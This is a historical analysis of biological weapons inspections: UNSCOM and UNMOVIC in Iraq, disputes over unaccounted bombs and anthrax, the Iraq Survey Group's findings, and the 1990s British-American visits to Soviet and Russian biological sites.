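Some of this may have been concealment, but honest laboratories make mistakes too. Yang recalls freezers in which a few vials out of hundreds had the right name for the bacterium but the wrong catalogue number. Inspectors without laboratory experience tended to find this suspicious, while those with it were used to clerical errors. Staff could usually explain the mistake, and if doubts remained, inspectors could grow the vial's contents to identify them.

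Yang's team worked in Iraq from June to September 1998. On its first four or five inspections it found all the equipment it expected, and close study of the videos revealed nothing seriously wrong. These findings are reassuring about the declared equipment but provide little evidence about places Iraq had not declared.

UNSCOM spent about $35 million a year on its biological, chemical and missile work combined. The real cost was much higher, because governments paid the salaries of most of the staff and supplied surveillance flights and laboratory analysis for free. The commission used more than 200 long-term staff and about 700 visiting specialists a year. It estimated that future monitoring would cost over $75 million a year, excluding aerial surveillance.

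Even so, experience was scarce. Most resident inspectors stayed for only three months. Members of the chemical team needed about two months to learn how Iraq's programmes worked, so they became really useful only shortly before they left.

Inspections also burdened the owners of the sites. Universities generally welcomed Yang's team, but factory managers complained that tours, interviews and equipment checks interrupted the production of milk and fruit juice.

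Inspectors had the right to arrive without notice, but travel times and flight rules could give sites hours of warning. From Baghdad, the chemical team needed two to three hours to reach sites in central Iraq and five to six hours to reach sites in the north and south. Helicopter flights required twelve hours' notice of the area they would cover. According to Yang, a plant can switch from prohibited production to civilian drugs within 48 hours, so a few hours' warning might not be enough to disguise a running plant, but it would be ample time to remove documents or a box of vials.

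UNSCOM also believed that Iraq tracked its teams and had learned to predict when and where some inspections would happen, and that this often eliminated the risk of discovery. If Iraq can prepare for a visit, p for that visit may be close to zero, and the total number of inspections becomes a misleading measure of the system's thoroughness.

### Did monitoring stop Iraq from resuming prohibited work?

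Inspectors found no evidence that Iraq resumed biological weapons work after 1991. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who managed the biological monitoring, concluded that the system deterred Iraq from restarting the work, according to The Trench. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reaches the same conclusion, and adds that Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis said in interviews that inspections were a deterrent. Kamel was well placed to judge, but he defected only four months after full biological monitoring began, so he could not have known how well it worked after that.

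The missile programme is a better test, because Iraq's behaviour changed when the inspectors left. Iraq was allowed to keep missiles with a range of up to 150 km, so it kept factories, engineers and test stands that could also be used for longer-range missiles. In 1992 and 1993 it secretly worked on two projects to convert the SA-2 anti-aircraft missile into one that could hit targets on the ground. It halted both projects once monitoring was fully operational.

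Inspectors had trouble judging the range of a missile still in development. A test flight might stay below 150 km only because the missile carried less fuel or its engine shut off early, and Iraq could change both later. In 1994 UNSCOM therefore limited the diameter of liquid-fuelled missiles to 600 mm, which inspectors could measure directly. In 1997 it banned the use of SA-2 parts in any missile for ground targets. Iraq never formally accepted these restrictions, but it kept to them until inspectors withdrew in December 1998.

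Iraq then began work on the Al Fatah missile in 1999 and the Al Samoud-2 in 2001. The Al Samoud-2 was 760 mm across and used a modified SA-2 engine, which broke both rules, and both missiles exceeded 150 km in some tests. Iraq declared building 97 Al Samoud-2s. Inspectors returned in November 2002, ruled the Al Samoud-2 illegal the following February, and supervised the destruction of 72 before leaving again in March.

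Sanctions might instead explain Iraq's restraint, since they restricted its money and imports throughout the period. Comparing Iraq's behavior over time helps separate the effect of sanctions from that of monitoring.

| Period | Monitoring | Sanctions | Prohibited missile work | Prohibited biological work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1993 | Not yet fully operating | In force | Two hidden projects | None found |
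| 1995–1998 | Operating | In force | No prohibited missiles developed | None found |
| 1999–2002 | Absent | In force | Two new missiles | None found |

For missiles, the pattern favours monitoring as the explanation for Iraq's compliance. Sanctions were in force in all three periods, so they cannot by themselves explain why Iraq observed the limits in one and broke them in another. But UNMOVIC also attributes the resumption to access to foreign parts and experience from earlier projects, which suggests that sanctions had become easier to evade. UNSCOM also wrote that some prohibited activities had continued during its first four years of monitoring, so monitoring did not stop violations immediately or completely.

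For biology, the same comparison is much less helpful. If Iraq did no prohibited biological work during four years without inspectors, whatever restrained it in those years may also have restrained it earlier. That could have been sanctions, the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996, an expectation that the inspectors would return, or some combination of these. UNMOVIC's 2006 summary concludes only that inspections combined with sanctions "may have been a deterrent".

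Inspectors may also have missed something. UNSCOM mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared, and it described biological monitoring as at best a deterrent at the sites it inspected. Inspectors could have missed a short production run in an ordinary laboratory, much as earlier teams missed the work at Al Dawrah. That does not make such a run likely, but the lack of evidence for one is less reassuring than it would be for missiles, which Iraq had to test in flight.

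The system also rested on a faulty baseline. The United Nations (1994) had said that confidence in monitoring would depend on a full picture of Iraq's past programmes. But inspectors carried out the baseline surveys that year, when Iraq still denied having produced any biological agents. They did not yet know that Al Dawrah had played a role in weapons production, so they could not give it extra attention for that reason.

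The Security Council asked a panel of experts in early 1999 how to restart the inspections. Their report, the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999), notes that UNSCOM had not designed the monitoring system to search for hidden weapons, because it had expected Iraq to disclose and give up everything first. The panel thought that a reinforced system could both monitor and search, but that the fewer questions Iraq answered about its old weapons, the more intrusive the monitoring would have to be.

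## Weapons Iraq could not prove it had destroyed, 1995 to 2003

In August 1995 Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and said it had destroyed them all in the summer of 1991. Iraq's claim to have destroyed them was probably true, at least in substance. But Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret, along with many of the records, and inspectors were still trying to check its account when war broke out in March 2003.

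### Destruction without witnesses

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its weapons under international supervision. Iraqi officials later said they had kept some for about two months because they thought the country's existence was at stake. Then, in early July 1991, Hussein Kamel ordered the destruction of filled bombs and warheads, bulk agents, missiles and launchers. According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), Iraq said it did this because the items would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM".

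By destroying the weapons secretly, Iraq prolonged the dispute over them by years. But it had left itself little choice with its biological weapons, because inviting inspectors to watch their destruction would have exposed the programme it was denying.

To confirm that a state has no weapons left, inspectors need to know how many it made and how many it destroyed. Iraq had made both numbers hard to establish. It said it had destroyed its production records and the inventory that listed its R-400 aerial bombs by serial number and contents. It had burned and blown up the bombs, leaving fragments that were dangerous to approach and hard to count. Much of what Iraq declared was therefore an estimate from memory, and the estimates changed. In 1992 it said it had made 1,200 R-400s, and after admitting its biological weapons programme in 1995 it raised the total to 1,550.

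By March 2003 UNMOVIC had sorted about 100 unresolved issues into 29 groups and listed what Iraq could do about each. For the R-400 bombs, Iraq could present any that remained and provide more documents on their production, inventory and delivery. If Iraq was telling the truth, it had burned the most useful documents and had no bombs to present, so the first request would have been harder for it to meet than for a state with a hidden stockpile.

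### Counting 157 bombs

Iraq developed the R-400 bomb in spring 1990 to drop chemical agents from low altitude. It held 90 litres and had a parachute to slow its fall. That August Iraq ordered another 200 bomb bodies for biological agents, with an epoxy coating inside and a black stripe outside. The coating took so long to apply that 25 were left without coating or stripe. Iraq said it had filled 157 and later destroyed them at the Al Aziziyah firing range, 75 km south-east of Baghdad.

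UNSCOM dug there in 1997 and verified 24 bombs, three of them intact, before the risk of unexploded munitions stopped the work. In February 2003, with war approaching, Iraq started digging again and invited UNMOVIC to watch. UNMOVIC (2004) reported that this second excavation produced eight intact bombs and components from 96 others. The sum is simple:

157 declared − 24 − 104 = 29 missing

Iraq said the other 29 were at the same site in a similar state, but it had found no more of them by the time the inspectors left in mid-March.

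The recovery of 128 of 157 bombs after twelve years fitted Iraq's account fairly well, as did the laboratory results. Liquid from two of the intact bombs contained anthrax DNA and the chemicals Iraq had used to neutralise the agent. The inspectors added in UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) that the strain was identical to the one Iraq had declared and matched the spores from the dump site at Al Hakam. They could therefore confirm what Iraq had destroyed, but they could not confirm the quantity.

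Even finding the last 29 bombs would not have proved that Iraq had destroyed all its biological R-400s. The base plates of biological and chemical R-400s looked exactly alike, so a plate in the ground could have come from either. Iraq itself had supplied the figure of 157, and UNSCOM could not account for at least 300 to 350 R-400s of both kinds. Photographs from October 1991, at least two months after Iraq said it had destroyed all its biological R-400s, showed some at an air base where it had never declared any. Even during the excavation, UNMOVIC doubted that digging could resolve the issue.

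By then the 29 bombs were hardly a military threat, and they mattered mainly as a test of whether anyone could trust Iraq's word. UNMOVIC later judged that any agent inside them would have degraded, even if the bombs were intact.

### Weapons the inspectors had already seen

The inspectors caused some of the uncertainty themselves. In October 1991, UNSCOM's chemical weapons inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty R-400 bombs that Iraq had made for biological agents. They did not understand what the black stripes and unusual coating meant. Iraq told them the bombs were chemical, which was plausible because the R-400 would have spread a biological agent badly. Its thick walls and small explosive charge meant that much of the liquid would have come out as drops too large to inhale. As they had at Al Hakam, where containment was poor, inspectors assumed that Iraq would not build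 something so far below the standard they knew.

In 1992, inspectors examined fragments of destroyed biological bombs and missile warheads, which Iraq again said were chemical. Biological and chemical warheads looked alike, and nobody took samples. After Iraq's admission in 1995, inspectors tested warhead fragments and found anthrax DNA.

A few samples in 1992 might have exposed the weapons three years earlier. The failure to take them also counted against Iraq later. In March 2003 UNMOVIC noted that UNSCOM had found only chemical warheads before the 1995 admission, and suggested that Iraq might have kept its biological warheads until then. A simpler explanation is that inspectors had seen the fragments but not tested them.

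UNMOVIC concluded that inspectors should examine every munition adaptable for biological use and find out the reason for any unexplained coating or marking.

### How UNSCOM came to depend on intelligence services

UNSCOM began in 1991 with about a dozen staff in New York and almost no resources of its own. The Security Council planned to fund it from Iraqi oil sales, but that money arrived only after Iraq accepted an oil export deal in mid-1996. Until then, the commission used frozen Iraqi assets and donations. Governments lent it experts, aircraft, secure communications and laboratories, and two of them shared satellite pictures. In autumn 1991, UNSCOM set up a unit to handle secret information from governments. By 1998, its office had just over 60 staff, more than 40 of them on loan.

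Iraq's deception made UNSCOM more dependent on this help. If declarations are false and officials rehearse their answers, inspectors need to know what people say and move when no inspector is present. After the revelations of 1995, UNSCOM put more effort into interviews, document searches and computer forensics. From late 1996, according to the Washington Institute, it systematically investigated how Iraq hid things, using American U-2 spy planes among other means. This brought inspectors close to Iraq's security and intelligence services, which a foreign government might want to study for reasons unrelated to biological weapons.

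In early 1999, after the inspectors had left, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The US government said its help had served the search for hidden weapons, and Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied that the commission had spied for anyone. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a receiver that picks up guards talking about hidden documents also picks up whatever else they discuss. A government that supplies the receiver and analyses the recordings can keep what it likes, with or without the commission's knowledge.

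The dependence itself is undisputed. UNMOVIC conceded that it had sometimes been hard to show objectively that staff on loan answered only to the commission. This was damaging for a body that relied on other governments' trust, even if all of those staff were loyal.

### The end of inspections in 1998

In the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, the Canadian verification scholar Trevor Findlay treats the spying allegations as an excuse that Iraq used to expel American inspectors and later to get rid of UNSCOM. This seems right about Iraq's motive, because Iraq had been obstructing inspectors since June 1991 and didn't need a new reason. But the allegations gave it a better argument to put to governments that already had doubts.

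In *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, Hatt (2001) blamed the permanent members of the Security Council for mixed motives. He also pointed to commercial interests elsewhere and widespread concern about the effect of sanctions on ordinary Iraqis. He wrote that UNSCOM functioned less and less well once the Council was visibly split. Hatt had been an UNSCOM commissioner while working for the British defence ministry, so he was close to events but came from one of the governments that supported the commission most strongly. He conceded that different leaders might have managed the last months better.

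Some permanent members of the Security Council disliked UNSCOM's confrontational methods and feared they would lead to American military action. In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and reached an agreement with Saddam Hussein, and the Council endorsed special procedures for inspecting presidential sites. The agreement soon broke down. UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and Iraq never let it return.

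### What UNMOVIC changed

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999, with France, Russia and China abstaining. Its chairman was Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iraq kept the new inspectors out for almost three years, which gave Blix time to build an organisation less open to the complaints made about UNSCOM.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
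|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly on loan from governments | Almost all UN employees, with a reserve of trained inspectors from more than 50 countries |
| Intelligence | Several senior staff dealt with national agencies | One office and the chairman received it, and nothing went back |
| Assessment | The same core staff inspected sites and judged the results | Separate divisions for collection and for assessment |
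| Equipment | Mainly from governments | Mostly its own purchases, including commercial satellite pictures |
| Samples | Sometimes only one national laboratory, and no share for Iraq | At least two of eleven contracted laboratories, one portion for Iraq and one in reserve |

The reforms included a rule that gave Iraq its own portion of the samples. Iraq had disputed several of UNSCOM's results but had no material to test. Under the new rule, it could check a finding itself, which would help expose laboratory errors and make unfounded denials harder to sustain. UNMOVIC also recorded who had handled each sample, and it alone drew conclusions from the results.

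The reforms made weapons expertise harder to get, because governments that lend staff also lend their knowledge of weapons. UNMOVIC later admitted that it needed more people who could recognise pieces of old prohibited weapons among Iraq's many conventional ones. The Washington Institute reported that some members of the Council wanted to keep experienced arms control specialists out of UNMOVIC to placate Iraq.

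UNMOVIC's independence also did not improve the tips it received from intelligence agencies. It could refuse to give them information, but it still needed theirs and usually could not question the original source. On 7 March 2003, Blix told the Security Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors (CNN, 2003).

### Four months of inspections

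Iraq let inspectors back in November 2002 under a unanimous Security Council resolution and the threat of an American invasion. In 111 days UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. Biological teams carried out 205 of the inspections. Iraq did not refuse entry to any site. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, January 2003) described the access as unfettered.

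Blix said Iraq's cooperation was good on process but not on substance. Iraq delayed surveillance flights and made it difficult to interview scientists without official minders. Its declaration of December 2002 did not resolve the main questions about the old programmes. Iraq had not properly identified the suppliers of almost 500 items imported for missile work, often writing only that they came from the "local market".

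The inspectors found fewer than twenty leftover chemical rocket warheads and the Al Samoud-2 missiles, whose range exceeded the limit. They found no biological weapons. Informants had described underground factories at sites ranging from the northern mountains to a Baghdad hospital, and inspectors searched the places they could identify, sometimes with ground-penetrating radar. They found none, though UNMOVIC accepted that they might have missed a concealed entrance.

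UNMOVIC's work was far from finished. It had visited only seven sites in the southern third of the country and had not installed its long-term monitoring equipment. It had also interviewed only a handful of the many people Iraq said had taken part in destroying its weapons in 1991.

### How missing quantities became evidence of weapons

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had biological weapons. Part of the public case rested on the old material balances. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax but could have made 25,000. The higher figure was UNSCOM's estimate of how much Iraq could have produced, and it did not show how much Iraq possessed.

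| Litres of anthrax | What the figure means |
|---|---|
| 8,445 | Production that Iraq declared |
| 15,000 to 25,000 | What Iraq could have made with the missing growth media (UNSCOM) |
| 22,000 to 39,000 | What Iraq's fermenters could have made (UNSCOM) |
| About 10,000 | What might still exist in 2003 (UNMOVIC) |

The last figure shows that careful inspectors could also be wrong. UNMOVIC had information it considered credible that Iraq had held 7,000 litres more agent during the 1991 war than it declared. Al Hakam and the vaccine plant at Al Dawrah could have produced that much anthrax in the first two weeks of January 1991. This would have required about 140 kg of yeast extract, less than the 167 kg Iraq claimed to have lost.

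UNMOVIC also believed that Iraq had moved its bulk agent away from Al Hakam before the bombing. Iraq said it had destroyed the agent at Al Hakam in July and August 1991, but at that time it was expecting inspectors there and cleaning the plant. Bringing thousands of litres of anthrax back then would have been reckless, so UNMOVIC doubted that the destruction had taken place as described. On 6 March 2003 it wrote of a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had survived.

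Each step is reasonable except perhaps the last, because Iraq could have destroyed the anthrax somewhere other than Al Hakam. After the war, Iraqi scientists told American investigators that they had destroyed anthrax in 1991 near a presidential palace at Radwaniyah, in Baghdad. UNMOVIC concluded in 2006 that Iraq might have made more anthrax than it declared but had apparently destroyed all of it in 1991. If the scientists were right, UNMOVIC had caught Iraq in a false statement about where it destroyed the anthrax and had wrongly inferred that the anthrax still existed.

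Three months after the working document, Blix warned in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003) against concluding that something exists "just because it is unaccounted for". His staff had relied on more than a gap in the accounts, but the warning applies to them too.

### The mobile laboratories

Several governments told UNMOVIC that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. Each laboratory was said to be a set of three trucks, one with fermenters, one with mixing tanks and one with equipment for processing and storage. The claim had some plausibility because Iraq acknowledged that it had considered mobile plants in the late 1980s, though it said it had rejected them as impractical.

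UNMOVIC found the reports "reasonably consistent", but it had no direct access to their sources. The American case rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA later judged to be a fabricator. Agreement among several governments is weak evidence when their reports come from the same person rather than from independent sources.

The claim was also nearly impossible to disprove. Iraq moved most of its goods in thousands of trucks, and it could have dismantled a mobile plant and used the parts for something harmless. UNMOVIC was considering movable road checkpoints, with helicopters and drones to follow suspicious vehicles. Running them would have required more staff and Iraq's active help, and the war began before UNMOVIC could set them up.

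### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the US government sent its own team, the Iraq Survey Group, which worked from May 2003 to September 2004. In *Finding the Truth*, Charles Duelfer described its task as searching for the weapons and investigating the programmes behind them. Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, took over the group from David Kay in early 2004. According to the Acronym Institute's summary, Kay's interim report of October 2003 described secret laboratories with equipment suitable for weapons research, but reported no weapons and no evidence of active programmes.

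The group concluded, though not with complete certainty, that there were no stockpiles. Duelfer told the US Senate that he could not definitively answer some questions about old stocks or transfers abroad, but RFE/RL quoted him as concluding that "it's my judgment that retained stocks do not exist". His team also had to rely on judgement, even after working for more than a year in an occupied country with no Iraqi government to obstruct it.

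The Iraq Survey Group found no indication that Iraq had studied agents for weapons purposes after 1991. But Iraq's intelligence service had run up to five laboratories around Baghdad until the war. Staff at one of them, inside a public health laboratory, had hidden documents before an inspection in 1998, and someone emptied the room in December 2002, just after inspectors returned. A scientist also said that a forensic laboratory had made 150 ml of aflatoxin in 1994 for tests on people. Much of this came from single or unconfirmed sources. If these accounts are accurate, they describe small-scale work that inspectors had little chance of finding.

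The group believed, mostly on indirect evidence, that Iraq intended to resume its biological programme at some point. Iraq had kept skilled people and useful equipment, had learned to make its own growth media, and had used the pesticide work at Al Hakam to preserve the plant and practise drying bacteria. This fits an intention to restart, but the same skills and equipment have civilian uses, so the conclusion is much weaker than the one about stocks.

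Duelfer's team also suggested why a country without weapons had behaved so suspiciously. The Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) described the weapons as a tool of Saddam Hussein's ambitions rather than an end in themselves. PBS (2004) reported Duelfer's view that Saddam wanted the world to think Iraq had more weapons than it did. Iraqi officials had told UNSCOM years earlier that they saw such weapons as a counter to Iran, a larger neighbour. Saddam thus had a reason to leave some doubt about Iraq's weapons, despite pressure from the embargo to remove it.

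### Did the inspections work?

Findlay argues in a piece for the Arms Control Association that UNMOVIC verified that Iraq had essentially disarmed, and that an American team with free access for more than six times as long failed to overturn its findings. The governments that went to war had better-funded intelligence services but were wrong about Iraq's weapons.

In June 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, said only that inspectors had found no evidence of continuing programmes or of significant quantities of prohibited items. He added that neither the inspections nor Iraq's explanations had shortened the list of items unaccounted for. But UNMOVIC had tested many specific suspicions and found no evidence for most of them, which should have made governments less confident that Iraq had prohibited weapons.

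How much a fruitless search should reduce confidence that Iraq had weapons depends on how likely inspectors were to find them if they existed. If an official was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons and inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of finding them, a fruitless search should reduce the official's confidence to about 47 per cent. If inspectors had only a 10 per cent chance, it should fall to about 89 per cent. People who believed that Iraq had hard-to-find weapons factories on trucks could therefore remain almost as certain after hundreds of inspections that found nothing.

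The pessimists had a serious argument. In the late 1990s UNSCOM's experts thought that a handful of missiles with dried anthrax or an advanced nerve agent would be enough to threaten Iraq's neighbours, and that inspectors could hardly hope to detect so little with confidence. They suggested tracking Iraq's weapons scientists, but Iraq refused. Iraq had lied about its biological weapons programme for four years and had then spent another four without inspectors, so no number of visits could prove that it had kept nothing.

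But this argument concerned what inspectors could rule out, and it gave no positive reason to think that Iraq had weapons. The inspectors' results were also the best current evidence. With more time, the inspectors could have searched the south properly and interviewed the people who carried out the destruction, but they would probably not have found the last 29 bombs or reached an exact figure for the anthrax.

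UNMOVIC's answer was to accept that some such questions would stay open and to rely on reinforced monitoring to catch any new production. Blix also expected the inspectors' continued presence to deter Iraq from reviving its programmes. But monitoring would have had to last for years, and Iraq had readmitted the inspectors only when an army was gathering on its borders. After that army left, the Security Council would have had to stay united in support of monitoring, which it had failed to do with UNSCOM.

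## Visits to Soviet and Russian biological sites in the 1990s

Iraq had to admit inspectors because it had lost a war. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council, so Britain and the United States could visit its biological sites only with its consent. Between January 1991 and January 1994, their experts made nine visits to seven nominally civilian sites and found strong evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the BWC. They never entered a military laboratory, and talks about access to these laboratories lapsed in 1996.

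### A weapons programme under civilian cover

The Soviet Union helped to write the BWC. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Soviet and American negotiators dropped on-site verification and a ban on research from an earlier British draft. In late 1971, a few months before the treaty opened for signature, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Scientists were to use genetic engineering to make microbes deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics and vaccines.

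Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, which the government created in 1973 and presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that grew microbes for drugs, dietary supplements and single-cell protein. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Zilinskas, 2016), this industry gave Biopreparat a plausible cover. Iraq later used single-cell protein as its cover story for Al Hakam.

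According to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025), the Soviet programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, while Iraq's had about 500 staff. Roughly 30,000 of the Soviet staff worked for Biopreparat, and many of its plants also made medicines and veterinary products. At least seven or eight plants were meant to start mass production before a major war, and Leitenberg estimates that together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. An inspector who visited such a plant in peacetime might find spare capacity but no agent.

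Few of the staff could have exposed the programme. Smithson describes four levels of secrecy. Scientists at the second level were told that their research would serve only to defend against an American weapons programme, and they learned that it was offensive only at the third level. Most scientists never knew the full scope of the work at their own institute.

### What the defectors changed

Western governments had suspected a violation since 1979, when anthrax killed at least 64 people near a military plant in Sverdlovsk and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. British and American intelligence had collected much more evidence by the mid-1980s, but David Kelly writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that it took a defector to get their leaders' attention. Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the visits and later advised UNSCOM.

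The defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in late 1989. The following March, the two governments jointly asked Moscow to end the programme. Leitenberg counts up to fifteen further approaches by July 1991. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it.

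Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, came to the United States in 1992 and could describe far more of the organisation than Pasechnik could. He had also been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits, so he could give the inspectors a rare direct check on their work, and he confirmed that their hosts had deceived them.

Defectors can also be wrong, as Curveball's stories about Iraqi trucks showed. Smithson notes that the CIA and the US Defense Department thought Alibek had exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union made or could make. But Pasechnik had named fixed buildings and described what was in them, so the visitors could go and look.

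### Four institutes in January 1991

In 1990, under pressure, Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit Biopreparat. Negotiators first had to settle the length of the visits, what the visitors could record, which vaccinations they needed and the boundaries of each site. As in Iraq, the delay gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

The team chose four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. Kelly gives few details about the one at Chekhov, near Moscow, but describes serious problems at the other three.

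- **Obolensk.** The hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and the aerosol test chambers, sealed spaces in which researchers spray microbes as a fine mist. There were also skirmishes over access to a chamber for explosive tests, which are much harder to explain as civilian research.
- **Koltsovo.** Laboratory staff said they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. The World Health Organization had authorised only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, to keep the virus. The officials could not properly explain why it was at Koltsovo, or why researchers were testing related viruses in an aerosol chamber.
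- **Leningrad.** At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. Such mills can also grind dried agent into particles small enough to inhale.

The visitors could not work through documents, and the two sides argued over samples. Kelly nevertheless concludes that this and later rounds confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites they covered and provided evidence of violations from 1975 to 1991. The evidence was mainly equipment that did not fit the stated purpose and explanations the team found implausible, with no "smoking gun".

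### The Trilateral Statement

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme, and in April he issued a decree banning such work. Leitenberg writes that Yeltsin also promised to dismiss the officers in charge but left them in their posts. After more reports from defectors, Britain and the United States concluded that the work was continuing and pressed Russia into a joint declaration that September.

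In the text, which the U.S. State Department published as *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent. Russia also agreed to visits to any non-military biological site "at any time", with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording. The visitors had to respect commercial secrets, and after the first visits Russia could make comparable visits to American and British sites.

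The Trilateral Statement lists visits to military facilities, "on a reciprocal basis", only as one of several subjects for working groups to address. Leitenberg and Zilinskas both write that Russia committed itself to opening these facilities, but the text is weaker than that. Russia had accepted the idea of military visits without agreeing to any procedure for them, so it could block them by failing to agree on one.

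The first test was a Russian commission's investigation of Pasechnik's old institute in November 1992, with British and American observers present. According to Kelly, the observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, and the observers left deeply frustrated.

British and American teams then visited plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk, a veterinary institute at Pokrov and, for a second time, Obolensk. Including the November inquiry, this brought the total to five non-military sites since the statement, as the British government told Parliament (Hansard, 1994). The rules allowed visits in batches of four, which led to disputes about what counted as one site. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors, but Russia treated these as separate sites, so the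 team would have had to give up a visit elsewhere to see them.

Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk all showed signs of weapons work since 1975, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. Their containment was also stricter than their current work required. At Al Hakam in Iraq, weak containment had led inspectors to doubt that the plant could make weapons. In both countries, checking whether a building suited its declared purpose was more useful than judging how safe it was in absolute terms.

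### Reciprocity as a bargaining problem

Gorbachev asked for nothing in return when he made his original invitation, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected to make visits of their own. Kelly thinks the prospect of return visits helped them present the arrangement at home and win over institute directors who had never shown their secret laboratories to foreigners. Britain and the United States, however, wanted something close to a challenge inspection. One party demands such an inspection at short notice because it suspects another of a violation, and that suspicion gives the suspected party no reason to inspect the other in return.

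In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites, three of which had belonged to the US weapons programme before President Nixon ended it in 1969. The team found decaying bunkers, derelict filling lines and partly dismantled test chambers, and declared that the United States had a mothballed capability. Kelly regards this claim as an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations.

Some of the Soviet suspicion may have been sincere. Weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB had briefed them on a secret American programme. Until 1971, the United States encouraged this belief by using a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that American weapons work was continuing. Leitenberg concludes that this did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. But return visits were one of the few ways to address such suspicions, and the December visit shows how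 easily a hostile visitor could interpret old ruins as facilities kept in reserve.

Russian teams made the next return visits in February and March 1994, to two Pfizer sites, an American government laboratory for animal diseases and the British company Evans Medical. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly doubts that the visits endangered those secrets, but they turned much of the American drug industry against inspections. The industry's opposition later contributed to the US rejection of a verification protocol for the BWC.

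Reciprocity therefore put part of the burden of inspecting Russia on companies that nobody in the West suspected, and that burden would have grown with every round. In three years the teams had seen seven of the 40 to 50 Soviet facilities. At that pace, visiting the rest would have taken another 14 to 18 years, and a strict exchange would have required Britain and the United States to open as many sites of their own.

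Kelly writes that reciprocity kept the process going but undermined Western confidence in it, and suggests that Western governments might have avoided reciprocity by negotiating harder. This seems optimistic, because Moscow could have withdrawn its invitation at any time and those governments had little to offer or threaten instead.

### The same access rules in Liverpool and in Russia

From 1993 the visits followed rules for managed access, which let a host shield unrelated secrets while inspectors answer an agreed question. The rules worked well at Evans Medical in Liverpool. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine that another agency produced for British troops, but the Russians suspected it of making anthrax. With help from government advisers, Evans gave the visitors enough access to show that it had done nothing illegal.

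Kelly says managed access essentially failed in Russia because it needs a high level of cooperation. An honest host that refuses entry to a room has a reason to offer visitors another way to answer their questions, such as a sample or a production record. A host that offers only a poor excuse makes visitors more suspicious, but they still cannot tell what is in the room, since a military laboratory may also have lawful secrets.

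The short notice also had the opposite of its intended effect. The rules required only 24 hours' notice, but the Russian government ran the Russian sites and had clearly prepared them. The visits instead surprised the American companies, which had nothing to hide from a weapons inspector.

### How the process stalled

In April 1994 the three governments met in London to discuss new rules and access to military sites. The proposed "Rules of the Road" limited visits to two days, defined sites narrowly and required both sides to agree on objectives beforehand. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their own past weapons programmes. Russia gave its account only in October, and that account fell well short of what Britain and the United States expected. Hansard for November 1994 still described the talks as a way of "establishing confidence in Russian compliance".

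The agenda then grew to include sites in other countries and sites active before 1975. Leitenberg blames the talks' failure on Russian negotiators and on Yeltsin's loss of interest. Kelly agrees that Russia's refusals were decisive but also describes a collective lack of resolve. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the US Secretary of State in April 1996, which nobody answered.

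Britain and the United States had other business with Russia that seemed more urgent and more likely to succeed. UNSCOM, by contrast, had compulsory powers and was backed by an embargo.

| | Iraq | Soviet Union and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Binding ceasefire terms | An invitation, then a joint statement |
| Choice of sites | Any site, declared or not | Non-military sites, in agreed batches |
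| Presence | Resident inspectors, cameras and tags | Occasional visits by small teams |
| Return visits | None | Eight sites in the United States and Britain |
| Cost of refusal | Continued embargo and possible military action | Mainly diplomatic pressure |
| Reports | To the Security Council | Secret, to Washington and London only |

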